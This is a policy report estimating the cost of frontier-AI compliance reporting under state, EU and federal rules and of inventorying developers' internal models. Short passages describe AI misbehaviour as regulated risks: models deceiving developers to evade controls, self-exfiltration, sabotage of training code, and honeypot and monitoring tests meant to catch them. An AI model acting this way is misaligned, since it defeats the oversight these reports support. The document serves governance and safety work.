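# What compliance reporting costs frontier AI developers

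## What developers must report and where the costs are expected to fall

For a company that trains the most capable AI models, compliance reporting means telling the public and the authorities in writing what risks those models carry and how the company manages them. California made such reporting compulsory in January 2026, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice sets out comparable reports for companies that have signed it. All three extend to models that a company's own staff use, often for weeks or months before anyone outside the company sees them.

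The filing requirements are much clearer than the amount of work they create for developers. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up its reporting, and expect later reports to cost little, but they did not measure any of this. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the law requires and what developers would write without it.

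### The laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) call the amended RAISE Act and SB 53 "substantially identical" in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

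Both laws apply to frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

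The reports concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. It does not cover ordinary product faults, bias or privacy breaches.

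California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. New York set up the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside its Department of Financial Services. The table lists the duties and their timing, taken from AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's (2026) text of the RAISE amendment.

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
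|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days | The same |
| Published transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra content from large ones | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | The same |
| Confidential summary of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that DIGIT accepts |
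| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | None | Every two years, and after a change of ownership or other material change |

The framework is a standing document in which a large developer explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous enough to need safeguards, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and how it manages risk from internal use. Neither state sets a minimum standard for the framework, as Delaney and colleagues point out, but a developer must follow whatever framework it publishes.

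Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model. Every developer must list basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model handles, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Both statutes define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company does not require this report, however capable it is.

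The summary of internal-use risk covers that gap. An earlier version of California's bill would have made developers' internal-use assessments public. Legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In the same round of changes, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a future audit requirement. The remaining reporting requirement is light. The developer sends a summary of "any assessment" it has made, and neither state's statute lists what the summary must contain.

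New York is somewhat stricter about timing, since DIGIT must agree to any schedule other than the three-month default. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes current guidance from the Department of Financial Services as setting quarterly deadlines. A large developer on the default schedule in both states would therefore file eight summaries a year. Because the two requirements are worded almost identically, the developer could probably use the same text for both filings each quarter.

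Incident reports are a different sort of burden, because nobody can schedule them. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

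The report itself is short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. In New York, that alert does not replace the 72-hour report to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Most of the expense probably comes from the monitoring needed to notice and classify incidents in time. New York's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

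New York adds a disclosure statement, in which a large developer gives its business names and addresses, its principal owners and three points of contact. The developer files through a portal that the state opened on 10 November 2026, and it must register by 1 January 2027. It also pays a share of DIGIT's running costs. The longer-term burden is uncertain because DIGIT can make rules and may consider further reporting requirements, including information on what happened after an incident. An estimate of New York's burden made in December 2026 therefore covers only the initial requirements.

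Developers that fail to file face penalties that are large for a paperwork violation, though not for companies of their size. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes it as similar to California's law with independent audits added.

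### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice explains how they can do so, but it binds only its signatories. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Signatories of the Code send a model report to the European AI Office. Measure 7.1, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, requires the report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Measure 7.3 requires a description of all security mitigations. Under Measure 9.3, signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

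It is less certain that these requirements apply to a model used only inside the company that developed it. The AI Act is not explicit about whether internal use is in scope. Delaney and colleagues think the Code arguably covers it, and some of the Code's text supports this reading. The glossary's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself, the list of risk sources includes the ability to automate AI research, and signatories must guard against sabotage or self-exfiltration by their own models (self-exfiltration means a model copying itself out of the company's systems).

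The European report also differs in scope. It covers one model and all its uses, whereas the American summaries cover internal use of all a developer's frontier models over a period. The underlying facts overlap heavily, so a company that keeps a good list of its models and what each one does could use it for both, instead of gathering the information twice.

### The federal proposals

No federal law imposes comparable duties as of December 2026. The nearest attempt was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) found in *US Federal* that its safety sections borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws. The draft would have required large developers to publish a framework and all frontier developers to publish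 transparency reports. Incident reports would have gone to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. The draft also provided for outside audits and would have displaced state laws on model development for three years.

The proposal's sponsors never filed it as a single bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that they split it into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The reporting duties moved into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

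That bill is being revised. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, but the full text had still not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would add disclosures about AI systems that help to build new models, that is, about internal use.

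The bill as introduced could lower reporting costs by replacing several state regimes with one federal regime. Trahan's revision could raise them, because a developer might owe federal reports and still have to file in any state with stricter rules. A bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

### Model cards, safety cases and internal-use risk reports

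A model card, or system card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, test results, risks and safeguards. Developers wrote them before any of these laws existed, and in both states a card can also serve as the transparency report. Some cards already include facts about internal use. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and confirmed in the model's system card that an early version had been available inside the company since 24 February, about six weeks before the announcement.

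A safety case goes further than a card because it must make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. For example, if a model writes code for the company's own training systems, the developer might argue that it isn't capable enough to sabotage that code unnoticed, or that it is capable of sabotage but human review and automated monitoring would catch it. Each argument needs its own tests, and a much more capable next version might invalidate the first argument but not the second.

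An internal-use risk report is a periodic report, usually confidential, on the risks from a developer's own use of its models. Delaney and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, have written a guide to producing a single report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. They divide the risk into two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals a model, and assess means, motive and opportunity for each. For a misbehaving model, evidence of means includes capability tests and measures of how much the model actually contributes to research. Evidence of motive includes "honeypot" tests, which give the model a chance to misbehave and record whether it does. Evidence of opportunity covers the model's permissions and the monitoring around it. The parts about employees would go to regulators in a separate confidential annex,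 because publishing details of the defences could help an insider evade them.

The guide deliberately asks for more than the legal minimum. A developer could probably meet California's duty with a far shorter document, so cost estimates for an internal-use report may be based on quite different amounts of work.

### The three-part claim

Charnock and colleagues also want developers to report more than the law requires. They propose fifteen questions about internal models, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Developers would disclose, among other things, what share of their internal computing goes to these models, how long the models run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to their training pipelines a human expert reviews. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use of the models changed significantly.

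The paper discusses cost in a few sentences of its limitations section. It states that its analysis "does not cover the time, staff, and resource costs" of reporting, and it asks future researchers to study implementation costs in more detail. It does offer a three-part expectation about costs.

Charnock and colleagues expect costs to concentrate first in the initial setup. Part of this work is listing the internal models a company holds and uses, and checking separate internal records against each other until they agree. (Charnock and colleagues include models that the public can also use, if staff give them sensitive work; others count only models that outsiders cannot reach.) The rest is setting up a reporting practice. They do not say whether lawyers, technical staff or a dedicated team should run it, because companies differ too much in structure. They prefer a standalone periodic report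 to an extra section in each system card, because cards would miss uses unconnected with any particular release. They accept that this means building something new, so some of the setup cost comes from their choice of format.

After setup, they expect the marginal cost of each report to be "comparatively low" for developers that already produce model cards, evaluation results and safety cases, because the fifteen questions draw on that material. This prediction does not cover a company that publishes model cards but has never written a safety case for internal use, because it would have to start one. They also say a developer could save further effort by making its public report from a redacted copy of the confidential quarterly summaries for California and New York. That would reduce the cost of the public report but not of the confidential one.

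Charnock and colleagues suggest that future work examine how templates might standardise reporting between developers "without mandating overly stipulative guidelines". They don't provide a template or estimate the saving from using one, although their table of questions could be a starting point for a template.

The prediction that later reports will be cheap is the most open to doubt of the three. The paper notes that internal systems can change continuously through further training, integration and redeployment, and that changes that call for a new report may be "quite frequent". If so, developers will have to keep updating the inventory and repeat some of the setup work every quarter. The paper's solution, taken from Delaney and colleagues, is to match the depth of a report to the size of the change, so that a quarter with only minor changes needs little more than a statement that the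 last safety case still holds.

Testing poses a similar difficulty. Two of the benchmarks that Charnock and colleagues want developers to report, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, consist of long research and programming tasks. These benchmarks are hard to run reliably and need substantial computing infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers already publish scores on them when they release a frontier model. But an internal version built between releases may have no scores, in which case the developer would have to run the tests for the report.

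## Estimates made before the rules applied

Charnock and colleagues did not quantify their expectation in hours or money, but others have estimated the cost of comparable rules. The US Commerce Department estimated the hours for a federal reporting rule in 2024, a policy group estimated the cost of a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2023, and a policy analyst asked chatbots for estimates in 2025. California's privacy agency estimated the cost of a set of rules for ordinary businesses and separated the first year from later ones. All of these were guesses made in advance, and none covered the internal-use summaries that California and New York now require. Still, their methods show fairly clearly which assumptions determine whether setup appears to be most of the cost.

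### How governments count the cost of a report

Governments mostly multiply. Under the EU's Standard Cost Model, officials take the hourly cost of the staff who do the work, the hours each filing takes, the number of companies and the number of filings a year:

cost per year = hourly labour cost × hours per filing × companies × filings per year

In the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), the hourly labour cost is gross pay plus overheads, which are 25% by default. Officials add the price of equipment or outside contractors where these matter, and deduct the cost of any duties the new rule abolishes. They assume every company complies, and count the hours a "normally efficient" company would need.

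One-off costs, such as working out what a new rule requires, have no frequency, so officials add them separately where they are significant. For a frontier developer, the first inventory of internal models would be a one-off cost, and each later update would be a recurring one.

The model then deducts business-as-usual costs, the costs of work that a company would do even without the rule. The remainder is the administrative burden attributed to the rule. The Commission gives the example of a company that must report several greenhouse gases under EU law but would have had to report carbon dioxide under national law anyway. If reporting carbon dioxide accounts for 60% of the work, only the other 40% is attributed to the EU rule.

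This deduction matters a lot for AI developers because they already wrote model cards voluntarily. Suppose a quarterly summary takes 100 hours, 60 of which go into test results that the developer would have written up anyway. The burden is then 40 hours. A regulator could correctly report that figure, while a finance director could correctly report the full 100 hours that staff spent.

California deducts only the work that existing law already requires. When the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) assessed its draft rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions, its economists counted only what the draft required beyond existing law, which they called the "regulatory delta". They assumed that businesses complied fully with existing law. A safety case that a developer writes voluntarily would therefore lower the estimated cost of a new rule under the EU method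 but not, strictly, under California's.

Under California's method, a law's estimated cost also depends on which laws came before it. Because California's SB 53 came before New York's RAISE Act, an economist using the regulatory delta would attribute most of the cost of the confidential summaries to SB 53 and almost none to the RAISE Act.

Officials must also decide which work counts as reporting. The EU model leaves out the cost of tests that a company must pass to get an authorisation or certificate. It also leaves out most of the cost of drawing up a safety plan, counting only the collection of information about risks and the filing of the plan. But it includes monitoring and assessments that a company needs to produce the information in a report. An evaluation of an AI model's dangerous capabilities could be counted or left out, since a developer may run it to decide whether the model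 is safe and then report the result.

The United States does much the same multiplication under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995. Nobody has to answer a federal information request unless it carries a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. To get one, an agency estimates the burden hours, which are the staff hours it expects respondents to spend on the request.

These estimates are often poor. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a 2018 review of 200 such estimates by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. In 76 cases, agencies had not converted the hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on an analyst's personal judgement, and hardly anyone checked the figure once the collection was under way. An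 official estimate can therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

The closest thing to an official cost estimate for frontier AI reporting came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys industries important to defence. BIS published its proposed rule on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The rule covered companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used, and companies that acquired a very large computing cluster.

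Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent it questions on four subjects:

- its training activities and how it protected them
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws
- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security

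The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to respond to any request for clarification. If it had nothing to report in a later quarter, it would have sent a short email saying so, and after seven such quarters in a row it could have stopped sending them.

BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined, and thought that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds. Fifteen companies would have averaged 333 hours each a year, or about 83 a quarter. Ten would have averaged 500 hours a year, and five would have averaged 1,000. The often-cited figure of 333 is therefore the lowest average consistent with BIS's estimates.

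BIS did not convert the hours into dollars, break them down by task, or separate the first year from later ones. At $56.40 an hour, the average wage that California's economists used for their privacy rules, 5,000 hours comes to $282,000 a year for the whole industry. Frontier developers pay their engineers and lawyers far more, but even at ten times that rate the total would be under $3 million.

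The estimate may also leave out some of the initial work of setting up reporting. BIS had already sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing such models. Under the new rule, companies that had answered in full would have reported only additions, updates and changes. They had already identified who held the relevant information and collected it once, and a yearly figure for the rule would not include that work. BIS did not say whether its "new respondents" included these companies.

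Industry groups thought the figure was much too low. In its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, dated 11 October 2024, CCIA argued that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, given how complex the information was. It cited "industry experience" but offered no figure. Its members would have had to file the reports, so it had a reason to make the burden sound heavy. Rinehart reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another trade group, also told BIS that the hours were too low.

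CCIA asked BIS to require reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and to allow 60 days for follow-up questions. It evidently expected each report to take substantial work, even after the first, since reporting less often would save very little if nearly all the cost lay in setup. CCIA also wanted companies to be able to confirm that a model they had already reported was still in operation, without describing it again. BIS had said that companies with no changes could send a simple notice, but CCIA found the text unclear on models that stayed in use.

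In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation objected to using computing power as a measure of risk, rather than to the estimated hours. It also warned that open-source projects would struggle to identify who possessed a model, because they may have no clear owner.

The only dollar estimate Rinehart found came from Peko Wan, chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency payments. She told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Even at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, $570,000 would pay for about 5,700 hours of work, more than BIS expected the whole industry to need. Wan's company does not train frontier models, and Rinehart doesn't say how she reached her estimate, so it is weak evidence that BIS was wrong by that much.

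Nobody can check the 333-hour estimate against actual hours, because the rule never took effect and no company filed a report under it. The rule was based on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

### The Future Society's 2023 memo

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, estimated the cost of compliance as a share of the total investment in a model. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put that share at 0.07% to 1.34%, with the lowest figure for the largest models. The group used the estimate to argue that legislators could safely impose stricter requirements.

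The memo estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a set of duties for general-purpose models that the European Parliament had proposed. The Future Society chose this version because it was the most demanding one then under negotiation. The estimate covered testing by company staff and by outsiders, as well as technical documentation with a quality management system (the written procedures a company uses to make sure it complies). It left out work that developers already did, such as their existing red-teaming.

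The memo's euro amounts show how the cost divides between these activities more clearly than the percentages do. The table gives these amounts for the smallest and largest models in the memo, measured by training computation. The totals and the shares in brackets are calculated from the amounts.

| Cost per model | Model of 10^24 operations | Model of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 (44%) | €644,042 (46%) |
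| External evaluations | €101,162 (12%) | €410,201 (29%) |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 (44%) | €360,000 (25%) |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of total investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

Documentation and quality management cost €360,000 whatever the size of the model. For the largest model, that is about a quarter of the €1.4 million total, and evaluations make up the rest. If an official treated the evaluations as testing and left them out, as the EU's cost model sometimes requires, the estimate would fall to €360,000.

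The Future Society based its evaluation costs on assumptions about staff. For the smallest model, it assumed five extra people for three months: two research scientists on about €425,000 a year and three operations or legal staff on €200,000. It lengthened the work by a third for every tenfold increase in computation, which gives a little over five months for the largest model. It put outside evaluators at $3,000 a day each. To allow for failure, it assumed a 10% chance that the smallest model would need a second external evaluation and a 90% chance that the largest would.

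The Future Society took its flat €360,000 from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, which estimated up to €30,000 for the technical documents of a high-risk AI system and about €330,000 for a quality management system. The group reasoned that general-purpose models are more complex but that Article 28b's paperwork requirements were less strict, and that the two differences roughly cancelled out. The cost is flat because the group borrowed it, and nobody had checked whether larger models need more documentation.

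The memo applies the full cost to every model, though a company would probably build one quality management system and use it for several. If it did, and maintaining the system cost nothing, a second model of the largest size would cost about €1.08 million, which is €330,000 less than the first, or 77% of its cost. Most of the cost would recur with each model because most of it goes on evaluations. This suggests that later reports are not cheap, unless the developer would have run the evaluations anyway. The Future Society assumed that it would not, since it counted only evaluation work beyond what developers already did.

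The percentages are also low partly because The Future Society counted the purchase of all the chips needed to train a model as investment in that one model. For GPT-4, it assumed 25,000 chips at $12,500 each, or about $312 million. Developers can reuse the chips for later models, but the memo ignored their remaining value. If the group had spread the price over several models, compliance would have been a larger share of the investment in each, though probably still a small one. It justified counting the full price by saying that frontier companies had to pay for the chips up front, because cloud providers often could not rent them enough.

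The rules have changed since December 2023. Article 28b was dropped during the negotiations, and the final Act and its Code of Practice have different requirements. The memo listed no private-sector model above 10^26 operations, which is now the threshold in both state laws. Its estimate was based on a company evaluating a model once before selling it, with perhaps one repeat after a failure, and did not include quarterly reports or models used only inside the company. The estimate is now useful mainly as a reminder that paperwork can be the smaller part of compliance costs.

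### Asking chatbots

Rinehart, who doubted the official figures, also checked them by asking three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to act as compliance officers at a company subject to the BIS rule and estimate the hours compliance would take. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. The official average was 333.

He concluded that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than official sources did, and took this as a sign that official sources systematically underestimate them. The three answers for the BIS rule don't support this, because one is below the official figure, one is 14% above it, and only Claude's is far higher. If only ten companies had to report, the official average would be 500 hours, and two of the three answers would be below it.

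No company has yet complied with the rule, so the chatbots had no timesheets to base their answers on. They may have repeated official estimates or trade-body complaints from their training data, along with the optimism or pessimism of those sources. The three chatbots' answers differ by a factor of four, which suggests that nobody knows the number. Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic" and offered the exercise as a gut check.

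His case is stronger for California's privacy rules. The state's economists estimated that the risk assessments the rules would require would take 120 hours in the first year. Estimates from Claude and Grok were 400 to 580 hours. ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours includes the state's figure, but for later years all three gave higher estimates than the state did.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) applied a similar method to the RAISE Act in June 2025. The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These estimates don't carry over directly to the final law, which is quite different from the bill as it stood then. For example, the bill required yearly audits by an outside firm and did not yet include the quarterly internal-use summaries.

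The *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an answer from the chatbot Claude that a user published, estimates the work required by the same early bill. It splits the work into eight tasks and gives a range of hours for each. Some tasks are mostly setup. Writing the safety protocol, for example, would take 400 to 600 hours in the first year and 80 to 120 in later years. Other tasks would still need most of their first-year hours every year. Coordinating the audit would take 300 to 400 hours at first and 200 to 280 afterwards.

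The totals are wrong, however. The chatbot gave 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 for each later year, but its eight tasks add up to only 1,900 to 2,600 hours in the first year and 800 to 1,115 in later ones. After setup, the yearly hours fall to 57% of the first year's by the stated totals, but to about 42% by the task list.

### First-year and later costs

The estimate for California's privacy rules is the only official one here that separates first-year costs from later ones. The rules would require businesses that handle personal data in risky ways to assess the risks and to send the state a short version of the assessment each year. They have nothing to do with frontier models, but the pattern of work is similar, because a company first has to find out what it does and then make regular updates.

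Rinehart recounts that the state's economists talked to people in the industry before estimating that a first risk assessment would take 120 hours. They expected later years to take 15% to 30% as long, or 18 to 36 hours, with the higher figure in the earlier years. The first year would therefore take by far the most time, as Charnock and colleagues would predict.

The first year includes both setup and that year's report. If the report takes 18 to 36 hours, as in an ordinary year, setup accounts for 84 to 102 of the first year's 120 hours. Cumulative recurring work would then exceed setup in the third year at 36 hours a year, or in the sixth at 18.

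The 15% to 30% range looks more like a rule of thumb than a finding, because the economists applied it to activities as different as risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and programming work on automated decisions. For the programming, they said they based the first-year hours on their own understanding of the rules and on comparison with the other estimates. The chatbots' cost estimates also fell after the first year, but by less. For risk assessments, Claude's and Grok's estimates for later years were roughly 40% of those for the first.

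In May 2025 the agency revised the draft, cutting back the rules on automated decisions and easing the audits. It projected that the changes would save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64% of the earlier draft's cost, according to National Law Review (2025). Most of the original estimate was therefore for requirements that the agency later removed or softened.

None of these figures gives a reliable split between setup and later reports for a frontier developer, but a made-up example can show the effect of different splits. If a developer spends 200 hours on setup and then 33 hours on each quarterly report, including the first, it spends 332 hours in the first year, almost exactly the BIS average, and 132 in the second. The table compares this case with one in which each report takes 100 hours.

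| Assumed case, with 200 hours of setup | 33 hours a report | 100 hours a report |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in year one | 332 | 600 |
| Hours in year two | 132 | 400 |
| Quarter in which recurring hours overtake setup | Seventh | Third |
| Setup as a share of all hours after one year | 60% | 33% |
| After three years | 34% | 14% |
| After ten years | 13% | 5% |

In both cases the first quarter is the most expensive, at 233 hours in one and 300 in the other. If "concentrated in setup" means only that the cost is highest at the start, both developers fit the description. If it means that setup makes up most of the total, the developer with 33-hour reports fits it for six quarters and the other for only one. (In the second quarter, the other developer's setup and recurring hours are equal.)

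A claim about setup's share of the cost therefore has to include the period it covers. A developer whose reports are short could reasonably say that setup will take most of its first-year reporting budget. A legislator would normally look further ahead. Rinehart, for example, added up the cost of the privacy rules over ten years, and over that period setup is a small part of the total whether or not the reports are short.

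The crossover depends only on the ratio of setup hours to hours per report. A developer that spent 2,000 hours on setup and 330 on each report would also reach it in the seventh quarter. BIS, CCIA and the chatbots disagreed about how many hours reporting would take, but even an agreed figure would test Charnock and colleagues' claim only if it separated one-time hours from quarterly hours.

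## Listing and reconciling a developer's internal models

Charnock and colleagues count an inventory of internal models among the setup costs. It would list the version, owner, uses, access and safeguards for each model. Even a company that spends billions on its models may have several partial lists instead of a complete one, because a single named model can exist in dozens of versions and different teams track different things about them.

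### Why a developer may have no single list

A developer that trains one model usually ends up with many. During a training run, it saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, to test progress or recover from a fault. It then makes more models through fine-tuning (more training on a narrower set of examples) and distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Researchers also use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because they lack the public model's safety training.

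Anthropic tested several training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 before it tested the release candidate. Some had broad safety training, and others had it removed. Delaney and colleagues note that the company also used a helpful-only snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. An inventory that listed Mythos Preview only once would omit this version, which is arguably more dangerous than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

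Public model names are a poor guide to how many models a developer has. When OpenAI published GPT-3, the name covered eight models, the largest about a thousand times the size of the smallest. Only some of those eight were ever released to the public. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) later reported that the name could apply to at least fifty models.

Some models never get a public name, so a list based on product launches would leave them out. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes two such models from Anthropic's August 2026 report. "Model 1" is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely inside or outside the company. "Model 2" is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic has no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release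 stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Tools make models even harder to count, because staff often use a model through a coding assistant or automated reviewer that may keep its name when engineers replace the model behind it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI systems, meaning a model together with components such as its prompts and the databases it can search, because these strongly affect what the model can do. Two tools built on the same weights can differ greatly in ability and in what they are allowed to access.

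In a large company, the teams that handle training, servers, security and safety probably each keep their own records. Each set can be good enough for the team that keeps it, but having separate sets makes it hard to say which model did which work, with which safeguards, over the past three months.

Developers already have some records to build on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and an appendix lists every Claude model by release date. The report discusses some variants separately, including a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. In its *deprecation commitments*, Anthropic also promises to keep the weights of every public model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for as long as the company exists. To keep that promise, it needs a record of which models have had significant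 internal use, so part of the cost of its inventory is a business-as-usual cost.

### Three definitions and six models

A company has to decide what counts as an internal model before it can list them. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research, development or core infrastructure. They name AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the systems the company uses to build and run its models. A model can count even if the public also uses it.

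Stix and colleagues count systems available only to the organisation that developed them. They limit their analysis to highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, since small specialised ones are less likely to cause severe harm. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and treats a system as deployed, rather than still in development, once it is doing useful work.

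Delaney and colleagues count unreleased models as internal, along with public models whose internal version has greater capability, more access or fewer safety filters. Their definition focuses on the extra risk of internal use compared with what the public already has.

Charnock and colleagues object to the exclusive definition because it leaves out public models that do sensitive work. It matters how much freedom a model has inside the company and who checks its output, whether or not customers can also use it. The history of Mythos Preview supports their objection. Once outside partners could use the model, it was no longer strictly exclusive to Anthropic, though its work inside the company need not have changed.

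Still, one reason to track exclusive models separately is that outsiders cannot test them, which makes it hard to assess what the most advanced ones can do and how much harm a thief could do with them. Charnock and colleagues accept this but prefer to call them "unreleased models" and treat them as a related problem. They add that any such model in use is very likely to do privileged work, and so to fall under their own definition anyway.

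An invented company with six models shows how much the choice matters. All six are general-purpose and highly capable.

| Model and its use | Charnock and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public flagship; staff use the customer version to generate training data | List | Omit | Omit |
| Public coding model; the staff version can change the company's training code | List | Omit | List |
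| Flagship without safety filters; testers use it to measure dangerous abilities | List | List | List |
| Unreleased next flagship; researchers use it to run experiments | List | List | List |
| Unreleased variant of the flagship, with the usual filters; it answers staff questions about pay and travel | Omit | List | List |
| Abandoned prototype; the weights are in storage and nobody runs it | Omit | Omit | Omit |
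| Number to list | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Two of the definitions each cover four models, but not the same four. Charnock and colleagues would include the public flagship because it helps make training data, and leave out the pay-and-travel assistant because its work is not privileged. Delaney and colleagues would do the reverse.

The coding model is a borderline case for Stix and colleagues. Customers can use the model, but only the company can use the system that connects it to the training code. If the company counts systems, it should list this one, which raises the total to four. The table uses Charnock and colleagues' narrower reading of the definition.

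Delaney and colleagues would want more detail on some of the four models than on others. They ask for a new risk report only when a system is riskier than anything the developer has already released. A system might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safety features, or was trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. The pay-and-travel assistant does not meet this test. The coding model is harder to place, because their definition includes extra access but these three examples do not, and they treat one additional tool as a minor change. Two or three of the four models would therefore need a new report.

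They would let a company that uses several similar models report on the riskiest and explain why the argument extends to the others. This may not work for the two clearest cases here. The next flagship is risky because it is more capable, and the unfiltered model because it never refuses, so evidence about one might be of little use in assessing the other.

The California and New York laws define frontier models by computing power and adopt none of these definitions. Delaney and colleagues advise at least a brief report on any model above the computing threshold, even if it is no riskier than a public model. If all six models exceeded the threshold, the company would have to consider five, since staff use all but the prototype.

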